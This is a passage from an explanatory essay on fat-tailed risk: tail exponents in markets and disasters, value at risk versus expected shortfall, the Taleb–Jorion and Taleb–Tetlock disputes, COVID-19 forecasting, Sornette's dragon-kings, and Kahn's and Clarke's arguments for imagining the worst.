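| US deposit rates | 25–31% | 19–28 |
| Sugar | 30% | 48 |
| Yen/dollar | 27% | 38 |
| Wheat | 2% | 49 |

The evidence easily supports the weaker claim. All 43 series in the paper had a daily kurtosis above 4, and even wheat's largest day contributed about three times as much to its kurtosis as the normal distribution predicts. The 1987 crash dominated the kurtosis of the S&P 500, so an investor measuring it a week before the crash would have found a quite different value from one measuring it a week after. Similarly, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* reports that a single pandemic observation in 2020 raised the kurtosis of weekly changes in US jobless claims from 8 to more than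 550.

Taleb also says that the tails stay just as fat over longer periods, but his own table gives this claim less support. Many economists expect monthly or quarterly returns to look more normal than daily ones, because sums of many independent changes tend towards the bell curve. In the table, kurtosis was lower for 66-day changes than for daily changes in 37 of the 43 series. The S&P 500's fell from 38.2 to 5.1 and the Nikkei's from 52.6 to 2.9, slightly below the value for a normal distribution. Taleb replies that kurtosis tends to drop in small samples and then jump when the next extreme arrives. Twenty years contain only about 76 separate 66-day periods, too few to settle the matter. An investor who holds shares for decades therefore has less reason to distrust the bell curve than a trader exposed to daily changes, but the data do not prove that relying on it is safe.

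The same paper allows a more direct check on the size of the extremes, because it measures falls in units of the mean deviation, the average distance of a day's change from zero. Across the 43 series there were 95 daily falls of more than 10 mean deviations, and their average size was 14.7. The 11 falls of more than 20 averaged 38.8. Under a normal distribution, falls beyond 10 would average about 10.15, because much larger falls are so much rarer. Under a power law with an alpha of 3, the average is one and a half times the threshold, or 15 for falls beyond 10 and 30 for falls beyond 20. The observed average beyond 10 is very close to the power law's figure. The average beyond 20 is higher than the power law's, but it comes from too few falls to mean much.

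### How strong is the evidence for a power law?

Benoit Mandelbrot, the mathematician later known for fractals, proposed power laws for market prices in 1963, after studying long records of cotton prices and finding a tail exponent of about 1.7. A power law with a tail exponent below 2 has infinite variance. If cotton prices follow such a law, their standard deviation is meaningless, because the measured value never settles however long the record becomes.

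Later work on shares has mostly produced higher exponents. A study of five-minute price changes, summarised in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), found exponents of 3.10 for rises and 2.84 for falls. *Estimating the tail index of Pareto-type distributions from geometric records* (2026) finds that daily changes in the Dow from 1985 to 2025 are consistent with an exponent of 3. Researchers call this pattern the inverse cubic law.

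With a tail exponent (alpha) of 3, the standard deviation is finite but the kurtosis is not, which explains why one day could dominate Taleb's kurtosis figures. This also undermines his broader charge that anyone who uses standard deviation in these markets is incompetent, because the quantity does exist, although estimates of it converge slowly.

The exponent remains uncertain. Published values for stock returns range from 2 to 5, according to a review cited in *Quantitative Methods in Finance*. A 10-sigma fall is four times rarer than a 5-sigma fall if the exponent is 2, and 32 times rarer if it is 5. This uncertainty is partly because analysts have to choose where the tail begins. *Does the Power-Law Advantage in the Tails Outweigh the Global q-Gaussian Description?* (2026) notes that different starting points can give different exponents, especially when the tail contains few observations.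 The tails for rises and falls may also differ. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, a Student t distribution matches the large falls of the S&P 500 but not its large rises.

All of these estimates are still incompatible with a normal distribution, and the evidence against it is much stronger than the evidence for any particular replacement.

### Earthquakes, pandemics and cyberattacks

Some hazards outside finance seem to have much fatter tails than share prices. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) collects studies that put the tail exponents for casualties in major earthquakes and in pandemics below 1. It also reports exponents of 1 or less for the worst cost overruns on information technology projects. When the exponent is 1 or less, even the average is infinite. No pandemic can kill more people than are alive, so the real average must be finite, but a planner who averages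 past death tolls will usually get a number that is far too low.

In September 2026, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, tested whether losses from cyber incidents follow a power law. A recent dataset lists only 24 cyber catastrophes in 30 years, too few for a reliable fit, so they had Google's Gemini language model read insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and pick out incidents that hit more than one organisation. They found more than 150 "cyber kittens", smaller events that they assume come from the same distribution as the catastrophes. A manual check of 600 claims found four mistakes.

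Insurance records don't show the full cost of many incidents, because policies have deductibles and limits. Henderson and colleagues used the number of victims instead, adjusted for how many claims they had from each year. All four known catastrophes of the period ranked in the top ten. The fit gave a tail exponent of 0.74, so an event ten times larger is only about 5.5 times rarer. In a stock market with a tail exponent of 3, a move ten times larger would be 1,000 times rarer.

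From this they estimate that an event causing losses of about $200 billion, 100 times the largest in their sample, should occur on average once in 206 years. They find this reassuring, since two natural disasters in the past 20 years each cost more than $200 billion. They say the result moves cyber risk towards the grey swans, because insurers now have some idea of how often events of a given size should happen.

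There are reasons to trust the 206-year estimate less than they do. Its standard deviation over 10,000 resamplings of the data is 621 years. The same method gives one event ten times the size of the largest in the sample every 28 years, whereas by one count there have been nine in the past 28 years. Henderson and colleagues answer that most of the losses fell between 1998 and 2004, but this also suggests the odds change over time. A lognormal distribution fits the data about as well as a power law, and its extremes eventually become much rarer.

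For an insurer, the exponent (alpha) matters more than the waiting time. If alpha is below 1, the average loss is infinite, so no premium would be high enough for an uncapped policy. Alpha may be higher for financial losses than for victims, since the cost per victim may fall as incidents grow. If alpha for victims is 0.74, the average financial loss is finite only if losses grow more slowly than the number of victims raised to the power of 0.74.

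### Value at risk

Value at risk, or VaR, summarizes a portfolio's risk as the loss it has a stated probability of not exceeding over a stated period. Suppose a bank invests $100 million and the portfolio's daily sigma is 1 percent, or $1 million. If returns follow a normal distribution, they fall more than 2.33 sigma below the average on 1 percent of days. If the average daily return is close to zero, the 99 percent one-day VaR is therefore $2.33 million, and the bank should expect to lose more than this on two or three trading days a year.

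VaR does not measure how much the bank loses on days when losses exceed the threshold. Expected shortfall is the average loss on those days. For the normal portfolio, it is the height of the bell curve at 2.33 sigma divided by the 1 percent probability of going beyond it, or $2.67 million. A second portfolio with the same VaR but a power-law tail with an alpha of 3 has an expected shortfall of alpha / (alpha − 1) times the threshold. That is one and a half times $2.33 million, or about $3.5 million.

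| | Normal tail | Power-law tail, alpha 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% VaR | $2.33 million | $2.33 million |
| Expected shortfall beyond it | $2.67 million | $3.49 million |
| Loss exceeded one day in 1,000 | $3.09 million | $5.01 million |
| Loss exceeded one day in 10,000 | $3.72 million | $10.80 million |

A risk report that contained only VaR would show these two portfolios as equally risky. Counting how often losses exceed VaR would not distinguish them either, because this happens on 1 percent of days for both.

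Expected shortfall is better, but it depends on alpha. Taleb argues that a change in alpha smaller than the usual error in estimating it can multiply expected shortfall more than tenfold. With the definition used here, that happens only when alpha is close to 1. Moving alpha from 3 to 2 raises the average loss beyond a fixed threshold by a third. But losses more than ten times the smallest one that the power law covers also become ten times more common. Since they are a third larger on average as well, their contribution to the total expected loss grows about thirteenfold. An insurer who covers only these remote losses is exposed to nearly all of this error.

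### The dispute between Taleb and Jorion

Philippe Jorion, a finance professor at the University of California at Irvine, wrote a leading book on value at risk (VaR). In *Risk2* (1996), he showed that VaR figures are subject to estimation error but still called VaR an "indispensable tool". With 250 days of normally distributed returns, the error is modest, about $0.1 million on a VaR of $2.33 million. However, that calculation relies on kurtosis and fails when the tail exponent, alpha, is 3.

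In an interview with Derivatives Strategy, *The World According to Nassim Taleb* (1996), Taleb attacked the engineering approach to financial risk, and Jorion criticised his position. Taleb (1997) replied in *Against Value-at-Risk* that they agreed on many core points. However, Jorion wanted to supplement VaR with other methods, while Taleb wanted to suspend it as "potentially dangerous malpractice".

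Several of Taleb's arguments do not depend on fat tails. One is that the hardest risks come from how people behave. The 1987 crash set off a sharp rally in bonds, so traders learned to expect one, and that expectation misled them, including Taleb, in the smaller crash of 1989. Another is that securities do not end up in a bank's portfolio at random. If a bank is buying a lot of Mexican securities, the sellers may know that a devaluation is coming, and no record of past prices would contain that information.

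He also rejected the claim that VaR would have prevented the bankruptcy of Orange County, California, which lost heavily on leveraged bets on interest rates in 1994. He wrote that a clerk with an abacus could have spotted the excessive leverage, because measuring it takes only simple arithmetic. An investor who has borrowed to hold ten times their own capital goes bankrupt after a 10 percent fall, however unlikely that fall was. This is a strong argument against relying on VaR alone, though it hardly shows that a bank with thousands of positions can do without any summary of them.

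In 1997 Taleb asked risk managers instead to say how much they would lose if particular securities reached particular prices, and to list such crisis scenarios "without unduly attaching probabilities". In his 2008 Edge essay, he called scenario analysis and stress testing (calculating losses in an assumed crisis) a "sucker's method" and said they were usually based on the past. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The 1997 list covers a portfolio's losses at given prices, which the bank can calculate. His later complaint is about treating one assumed crisis as a guide to how bad the next could be.

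LTCM's collapse the year after the exchange gave both Taleb and Jorion some support. It showed that a fund with precise VaR figures could fail completely, as Taleb had warned, but Jorion could reply that LTCM had used VaR badly by estimating it from too short a history. Taleb also predicted that bankers would use VaR as an excuse, blaming blow-ups on unforeseeable events, and the "10 sigma" and "25-standard deviation" explanations of 1998 and 2007 fit that prediction rather well.

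### Do risk models create risk?

Taleb made a stronger claim in 2011, when he testified about the Office of Financial Research, which Congress had created after the 2008 crisis to collect and analyse data on risks to the financial system. He argued that measuring risk with models increases it, particularly hidden risk, even when people know the numbers are unreliable. His evidence came mostly from psychology. In one experiment, German judges who rolled dice before passing sentence gave longer sentences after a high roll. In a study by Mary Kate Stimmler, people took more investment risk when they saw a complicated formula than when they saw a simple one that gave the same result.

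These experiments make the effect plausible, but they did not compare banks that used risk models with banks that did not. Jorion had tested a related charge, that VaR makes markets less stable by forcing banks to sell at the same time. A news report, *VAR “not to blame” for 1998 crisis, says leading academic* (2002), quotes him as finding no evidence for it. That result does not refute Taleb, whose claim is about the risks people take before a panic, not the selling during one.

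Other defenders argue that Taleb was attacking a model nobody believed in. Falkenstein, who was leading a VaR project when the debate began, says in *Nassim Taleb's Black Swan* (2009) that practitioners treated the bell curve as an approximation and adjusted it with judgement. He cites option prices from May 2006, when General Motors shares traded at about $32 amid fears for the company. Options that would pay out around that price implied a yearly volatility of 60 percent, while those that would pay out only below $15 implied 140 percent. Traders were therefore charging much more for protection against a collapse than the bell curve would justify, and Falkenstein thinks buyers on average paid too much for it.

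Falkenstein blames the mortgage losses of 2007 on the assumption, shared by bankers, regulators and politicians, that house prices would not fall. He also says some banks calculated VaR using data from the calm 1990s. This argument defends the formula but concedes much of Taleb's case, because VaR calculated from calm years is most reassuring just before a crisis. The claim that everyone knew about fat tails is also hard to reconcile with a chief financial officer explaining his losses in standard deviations.

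Specialists did have better tools. Volatility models such as GARCH let sigma change from day to day, so a large move raises the next day's forecast of sigma. They can account for several violent days in a row, because after the first, the next is fewer sigmas from the mean. They cannot predict a shock that arrives in a calm market. Taleb says these models fail in practice, and he shows that across his 43 series, large deviations in one year did not predict large deviations in the next. But he also found that ordinary fluctuation in one period did predict ordinary fluctuation in the next, which is the regularity these models use.

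Extreme value theory fits a distribution to only the largest observations, so thousands of ordinary days don't determine the shape of the tail. In 2009, Taleb wrote that it had "failed completely" in the crisis, because it still needs an estimate of alpha. By 2020 he had partly changed his view. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* applies the theory to large falls in the S&P 500 and recommends basing policies on expected extremes when tails are fat. The theory at least makes the uncertain estimate explicit, whereas the normal distribution fixes the shape of the tail in advance.

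### From VaR to expected shortfall in bank regulation

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, amended its rules in 1996. From January 1998, banks could use their own VaR models to work out how much capital they had to hold against trading losses, as Jorion explains. They had to calculate VaR over ten days and multiply it by at least three. GlobalCapital's *Value-at-Risk and Market Crashes* credits the regulators with foresight for including the multiplier, which allowed for the models' shortcomings.

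For the $100 million portfolio, the ten-day VaR is $2.33 million times the square root of 10, or $7.4 million, and three times that is $22.1 million. If the portfolio had tracked the Dow in October 1987, it would have lost $22.6 million on Black Monday alone and $30.7 million over four days. A bank holding capital of three times the bell-curve estimate would have fallen just short of covering the worst day on record, and well short of covering the four-day loss.

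After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee first added a "stressed" VaR, which banks had to calculate from a period of severe losses, so that a few quiet years could no longer shrink the charge. In 2016 it adopted a standard, revised in 2019, that replaces 99 percent VaR with expected shortfall at the 97.5 percent level, which is the average loss on the worst 2.5 percent of days. For a normal distribution the change makes almost no difference, because expected shortfall is 2.34 sigma and VaR is 2.33. For the power-law portfolio with the same VaR, expected shortfall is about $2.57 million, only 10 percent above the VaR, because the average includes many moderately bad days that dilute the extremes. The average also depends on about six days in each year of data.

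Canada and Japan put the new standard into effect in 2024. The European Union postponed its market-risk rules to January 2027, so its banks still used VaR to calculate their capital requirements during 2026. US regulators proposed their own version in 2023 but did not adopt it in that form.

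## Whether forecasters can predict rare, large events

Taleb argues that many forecasts of wars, pandemics and crashes, like value at risk, leave out how large the event will be. A forecaster can correctly predict a war and still misjudge its death toll by a factor of ten, and the death toll is what a government has to prepare for.

### Whether it happens and how large it is

*On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) distinguishes binary forecasts, which concern only whether something happens, from payoffs, the gains or harms that follow. In one example, a trader tells his manager that the market will probably rise, and the manager is furious to find that he has bet on a fall. The forecast and the bet are consistent if, for instance, the market has a 70 percent chance of rising by 1 percent and a 30 percent chance of falling by 10 percent,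 because a bet on a fall then gains 2.3 percent on average.

If the sizes of wars or other events follow a power law with tail exponent alpha above 1, the average size of events beyond a threshold K is alpha × K / (alpha − 1). This is K plus the average excess over K, which is K / (alpha − 1). The excess comes from adding up the chances that an event beyond K also passes each larger size. The same formula gives the expected shortfall of a portfolio with power-law losses.

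| Alpha | Average size beyond K | Median size beyond K | Share of these events larger than 10K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5K | 1.26K | 0.1% |
| 2 | 2K | 1.41K | 1% |
| 1.5 | 3K | 1.59K | 3.2% |

Suppose that war deaths follow a power law with an alpha of 1.5, and that a forecaster correctly predicts a war with more than 100,000 deaths. Half of such wars would kill fewer than about 159,000 people, but the average would be 300,000 deaths, and about one in 32 would kill more than a million. If the tail were thin instead, the average beyond a high threshold would be barely above the threshold, so a yes-or-no forecast would be a fair substitute for a forecast of size.

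Nobody knows alpha for wars precisely. The figures Taleb gave in 2008 implied a value of 2, but *The Probability Conflation* (Taleb, Richman and colleagues, 2023) puts it well below 1, where the formula breaks down. If alpha were 0.7 and no war could kill more than 8 billion people, wars with more than 100,000 deaths would kill about 6.7 million people on average, and wars with more than 100 million deaths would account for about three quarters of that average.

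Psychologists have often found that people overestimate the chances of rare events. Taleb objects that people can overestimate a probability and still underestimate the expected harm. Suppose a loss above $1 million has a 1 percent chance and someone puts it at 2 percent. If they multiply that by $1 million, they expect to lose $20,000. But if losses follow a power law with an alpha of 1.5, those above $1 million average $3 million, so the expected loss is $30,000.

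AI language models have overestimated the chance of rare events and underestimated how large outcomes would be. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (November 2026), Lee, Merrill and colleagues asked 24 models to forecast events in simulated worlds, which the researchers could replay 1,000 times to find the true odds. In a strategy game, the models gave average probabilities of 13 to 34 percent to events whose true average was 2 percent. The models also gave values that they estimated an outcome had a 25 percent chance of exceeding, but at the longest forecast horizon, outcomes exceeded those values 56 percent of the time. Their upper estimates were also too low for historical measles cases in the United States.

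### What Tetlock's tournaments measured

The best evidence that people can forecast at all comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. According to Edge's *How to Win at Forecasting*, his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* showed that accurate long-term political forecasting is more or less impossible. The US intelligence community then funded a search for methods that work over shorter periods. Its research agency, IARPA, ran tournaments from 2011 to 2015 in which five university teams competed. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the tournaments produced over a million forecasts.

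Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won the forecasting tournament. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) credit training against common biases, incentives for rigorous thinking in teams and prediction markets, better algorithms for combining forecasts, and putting the best performers, the "superforecasters", into teams of their own.

The tournaments used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70 percent for an event that happens scores 0.09. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, report average scores on more than 400 questions that were 25 to 70 percent lower than those of the control group, the rival teams and a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified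 information. That is strong evidence of a skill that national security work needs. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgments by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners, and found them overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives.

But IARPA chose questions that its question writers thought had a 10 to 90 percent chance of a yes answer, partly because nobody can show much skill on questions that are nearly certain. The results are therefore little evidence of whether forecasters can predict rare events. The Brier score is also a poor measure of that ability. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives a hypothetical example with 50 questions that are coin flips and 50 about events with a 5 percent chance. A forecaster who gets every rare event exactly right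 and guesses on the coin flips scores 0.125. A forecaster who can't tell which rare events will happen, but improves on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15, scores about 0.10, which is better because lower Brier scores are better.

Taleb and Tetlock once agreed on much of this. In their 2013 paper, *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, they wrote that binary bets are largely immune to black swans, that most real exposures are not, and that hedging real exposures with binary bets can be disastrous. They came to disagree about what this implies for forecasting tournaments, and COVID-19 led them to argue about it in print.

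### The dispute over COVID-19 forecasts

In March 2020 the epidemiologist John Ioannidis warned that governments were making decisions about the new virus without reliable data. That June, he and two co-authors wrote that COVID-19 forecasting had failed. *The system-wide effects of dispatch, response and operational performance* quotes their list of reasons, which includes poor data, wrong assumptions, group-think and selective reporting.

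Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, agreed that the forecasts were bad but thought the critics were making the same mistake as the forecasters by treating a single number as a sensible description of a pandemic. Small errors in a growth rate become large errors in the number of cases because the rate is in an exponent. If infections grow at a continuous rate of 0.25 a day instead of 0.20, there are about 20 times as many after 60 days.

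They also rejected Ioannidis's call for better evidence before acting. They argued that uncertainty about a contagious disease is a reason to act early, just as passengers who doubt the pilot's skill get off the plane while they can instead of waiting for more data.

Ioannidis and colleagues compared the daily risk of dying from COVID-19 for people under 65, in 17 of 24 hotbeds, with the risk of driving 13 to 101 miles. Taleb and colleagues replied that car accidents are not contagious. A person's own risk may be similar in both cases, but if 1,000 more people than usual die in a season, car accidents are almost certainly not the cause.

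Taleb and Ioannidis also argued about selection bias. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, found extremely fat tails in the death tolls of past pandemics and concluded that uncertainty about the parameters easily invalidates both single-number estimates and scenario analyses. Ioannidis and colleagues objected that the data left out tens of millions of outbreaks that must have killed only a couple of people each. Taleb and colleagues answered that the study concerned pandemics with more than 1,000 deaths, and that extreme value theory is meant to be applied only to large events. They also drew nine random samples of 30 from the 72 pandemics, and the estimated tail exponent stayed fairly stable.

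This is a good answer about the shape of the tail, but small outbreaks still matter because they determine how often an early alarm would be false. In January 2020 nobody knew whether the new virus would pass 1,000 deaths. Taleb and colleagues favour measures they consider cheap, such as border monitoring, masks and limits on superspreader events, and cheap measures can be worthwhile even if most alarms are false. How cheap they have to be depends on how many outbreaks a government would react to, which the paper does not give.

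The later record of COVID-19 forecasting supports some of what each side said. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two thirds of the models did worse than assuming that case numbers would not change, and that errors grew as the pandemic went on. Many teams gave ranges, which ought to have met Taleb's objection to single-number forecasts. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluated 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases, one to four weeks ahead, from 24 teams. Ranges that should have contained the outcome 95 percent of the time contained it less than half the time while the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves were growing. The statistician Andrew Gelman had said during the dispute that Taleb was right about single numbers, but that forecasting whole distributions was really hard.

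### Tetlock's reply

In the same paper, Taleb and colleagues called superforecasting a "masquerade" that uses sports-like tournaments instead of extreme value theory to estimate tails. Tetlock and colleagues replied in the same journal, the *International Journal of Forecasting*, that they had never aimed to estimate tails. Their programme was meant to improve intelligence analysts' answers to questions that would resolve soon. They also pointed out that Taleb had praised Tetlock's earlier tournaments in *The Black Swan*, when the results showed that experts forecast badly.

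Their main argument borrows from signal detection theory, which treats the ability to tell real threats from false ones separately from the choice of when to sound the alarm. In their rough illustration, when both groups catch half of all real events, superforecasters raise false alarms in 16 percent of the other cases and ordinary forecasters in 31 percent. A government could both improve this trade-off, as Tetlock's programme tries to do, and accept more false alarms to miss fewer catastrophes, as they say Taleb wants.

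The illustration works less well for rare events. For an event with a 30 percent chance, the superforecasters raise about three false alarms for every four correct alarms. With the same skill, they would raise about 320 false alarms for every correct one for a 1-in-1,000 event. Tetlock and colleagues partly concede this. They expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events get rarer, although they say nobody knows how rare an event must be before the benefit disappears.

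Tetlock and colleagues' other argument is harder to answer. Governments cannot prepare for every threat that someone can describe, so they have to set priorities, and those priorities depend on judgments of probability even if nobody writes them down. Taleb and colleagues had allowed that some risk claims are frivolous, and Tetlock and colleagues ask how anyone can dismiss such a claim without judging how likely it is. They also ask what a prudent US president would have done in the autumn of 2019 on learning that the chance of a pandemic in 2020 was 10 percent rather than 1 percent.

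Taleb and colleagues replied that the 2013 paper had said the opposite of what Tetlock claimed, and that skill in predicting a probability "provides no information" about expected harm. They asked whether raising the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15 to 17 percent would change any decision, and why superforecasters needed public money and charitable grants if their forecasts were so useful.

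Taleb's claim of "no information" is too strong when the tail exponent alpha stays constant and above 1, because expected harm is then proportional to probability. An increase from 1 to 10 percent multiplies the expected harm by ten. His claim holds when the shape of the tail also changes. If the chance of passing a threshold K falls from 2 to 1.5 percent while alpha falls from 3 to 1.5, a binary forecast shows a lower risk, but the expected loss rises by half, from 0.030K to 0.045K.

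Taleb and colleagues also prove that a small error in a probability can become an infinite error in size, because their proof lets the probability come arbitrarily close to zero. If a forecaster can narrow the probability to between 1 and 2 percent, and alpha is 1, the corresponding size is uncertain by only a factor of two. Tournaments could also ask about several thresholds. A forecaster who gives a 10 percent chance to more than 100,000 deaths and a 1 percent chance to more than a million implies an alpha of 1. Tetlock and colleagues accept that tail risks would need questions about whole distributions and a scoring rule that punishes missed rare events much more heavily.

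### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Tetlock and his colleagues had already begun to study the most extreme events. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) acknowledged that ordinary tournaments are "misaligned" with that task, because feedback is slow and there are few good proxies for the distant future. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to get around these problems with a tournament of 169 people, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts on particular threats. Participants worked through four stages and were rewarded for persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts. The organizers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years.

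| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that participants' forecasts differed most on AI and least on nuclear war. Few participants changed their minds, even though the institute paid people for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because the prospect of embarrassing feedback was so remote. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run.

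There are reasons to doubt both columns of the table. Forty-two percent of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks unusually seriously, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. A commenter on the announcement said that 51 percent of the experts and 19 percent of the superforecasters dropped out. In a related survey, members of the public estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that tournament participants were probably less susceptible to this, but nobody had tested them.

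The first check on accuracy came in 2025, when 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The most striking miss reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* concerns the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Across this question and three on AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

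Even perfectly calibrated forecasters should see a 2.3 percent event happen about once in 43 tries, so the Olympiad result alone would prove little. Forecasters underestimated AI progress in all four misses, but these probably reflect one mistake about the pace of AI more than four separate ones. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 32 times as much and the median expert 60 times as much.

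Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and one extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did much better than individuals, but not better than the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. A forecast of no change, like that of Taleb's turkey, is accurate until the rare event occurs, so a few years of results cannot show who is better at foreseeing catastrophes. Accuracy on the 38 questions also had no clear relation to people's views on long-run risk, so it does not settle whether the experts' 6 percent estimate or the superforecasters' 1 percent estimate deserves more trust.

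### Dragon-kings

Didier Sornette, a physicist and professor emeritus at ETH Zurich, thinks Taleb is wrong about crashes in particular. In *Mastering Uncertainty*, Sornette (2025) writes of "the myth of black swans" and says that many extreme events are dragon-kings, which are huge but come from identifiable mechanisms. In a bubble, rising prices attract buyers, who push prices up further. The price grows at an ever faster rate, which cannot last, so the market becomes fragile well before anything triggers the crash.

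Sornette's group looks for this build-up with the log-periodic power law model. In a common form of it, the logarithm of the price is

A + B(T − t)^m + C(T − t)^m × cos(w × ln(T − t) − f),

where t is today's date and T is the critical time, when the bubble is most likely to end. The B term describes the accelerating rise. The C term adds oscillations that speed up as T approaches, so that peaks might come 16, 8, 4 and 2 months before the end. Analysts fit all seven constants, including T, to past prices. The group says that a bubble may end in a crash or deflate gently, which makes it hard to say when a warning has failed.

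Sornette cites warnings issued before US house prices peaked in 2006 and before major falls in Chinese shares. He and a co-author posted the housing forecast in June 2005. But the 2025 paper does not report how many warnings the group issued or how many were false alarms, and without those numbers two successes are weak evidence. *Financial bubbles* (2014) adds a prediction of the fall in oil prices in 2008.

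The group has done more systematic tests. *Diagnosis and Prediction of Tipping Points in Financial Markets* (2010) uses error diagrams, which plot the share of events a method misses against the share of time it spends on alert, so a method can't score well by warning constantly. The paper reports highly significant results on data not used to build the method.

Assessments from outside the group are less favourable. *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model* (2010), a study of Hong Kong's Hang Seng index, describes the model as having seven parameters fitted to very noisy data. It notes that the predicted date can depend on which stretch of prices the analyst uses, and that some signals are followed by a smooth decline or even a further rise. It discusses two predictions that were published in advance, one of which was right and the other wrong.

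James Feigenbaum, another critic, tested for log-periodic oscillations before the crash of October 1987. He could not rule them out using all the data up to the crash, but could once he removed the last year. Sornette and Johansen, in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, call it naive to discard the data nearest the critical point, where the pattern should be clearest. Their statistical point is reasonable, but it is little help to a bank, which would have had to act on a signal that became clear only in the final year.

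*When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?* (2026) tested the same model on simulated networks, where the researchers knew how each failure arose. The model gave early, accurate forecasts when the process produced log-periodic oscillations. It often fitted the data closely even when the process did not produce them, and the paper identifies false confidence as the main practical risk. The paper recommends checking that the data contain several distinct cycles before trusting a forecast.

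These outside tests make it unsafe to treat a good fit as a forecast, though they do not refute the housing or Chinese warnings, which none of them covers. The method also cannot predict shocks that come from outside the system, since share prices in 2019 could not have shown signs of the coming pandemic.

Sornette says that prediction should be more like medical diagnosis, in which a doctor finds signs of danger without saying when the patient will fall ill. Taleb did something similar in 2006, when he wrote that the US mortgage company Fannie Mae seemed to be "sitting on a barrel of dynamite, vulnerable to the slightest hiccup". He gave no date, trigger or probability. The US government had to take over the company in September 2008.

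## The arguments for and against imagining the worst

Taleb's warning about Fannie Mae described a danger without giving its odds. Some writers want governments and firms to do this routinely, working out what a disaster would involve before anyone knows how likely it is. The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks gave the idea official support when it blamed a failure of imagination. The argument is much older, though, and its most notorious defender wrote about nuclear war.

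### Kahn on nuclear war

In 1960 the American strategist Herman Kahn published *On Thermonuclear War*, which covered how such a war might start, how a country might fight it and how the survivors might recover. The book sold 30,000 copies, according to *Herman Kahn*, a paper from the Hudson Institute, the research organisation he co-founded. Many critics objected more to his writing about the subject at all than to his conclusions.

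Kahn (1962), in *In Defense of Thinking*, answered them by comparing silence about nuclear war to Victorian England's silence about forced prostitution. Traffickers forced thousands of girls a year into brothels, he wrote, and the trade lasted partly because decent people could not discuss it. The silence kept the public from acting and left the girls unprepared. He argued that nuclear war might be immoral or insane, but "it is not impossible", and a country that keeps nuclear weapons runs the risk whether or not anyone talks about it.

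One objector compared the problem to a parent in a burning building who can save only one of two children, arguing that the parent will decide on the spur of the moment and that agonising about it years earlier would not have helped. Kahn replied that a nation's options in a crisis depend on what it has prepared. Others said that rational analysis is useless when leaders may act irrationally. Kahn pointed out that an engineer can design a safety system for an asylum by planning for irrational inmates, and that nobody would have the inmates design it.

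Kahn accepted that people are often better off ignoring dangers they cannot reduce by thinking about them. He also warned against assuming that the worst is inevitable, because people who believe this stop preparing, or start to favour a preventive war or excessive concessions.

Some critics objected instead, according to Prospect, that Kahn was thinking about the unknowable and using war games, models and scenarios in place of experience. In *Closed System*, an early hostile review, Shuttleworth mocked Kahn's thesis that civil defence could keep a nuclear war from causing total devastation. If everyone moved to the moon, he wrote, a nuclear war on earth would have a very low casualty rate. The joke illustrates how a scenario's conclusion depends on what its author assumes. Kahn could not check his assumptions against a real nuclear war, because no one had fought one. His scenarios are therefore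 better evidence about which preparations would matter than about how many people would die.

### Clarke's possibilistic thinking

In *Worst Cases* (2005), the sociologist Lee Clarke extended the argument to disasters in general. Clarke uses "probabilism" for the view that the only rational way to think about danger is to ask how likely it is. Possibilistic thinking means asking how bad an outcome could be. Clarke wants it to balance probabilism rather than replace it, and repeats in a 2008 article, *Possibilistic thinking*, that it does not mean ignoring likelihood.

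Clarke's main reason for imagining the worst is that large disasters do not form a meaningful distribution that approximates a normal curve. This conflates two problems. Many disasters do follow a distribution, but it is fat-tailed. The more serious problem is that there are often too few cases to estimate that distribution.

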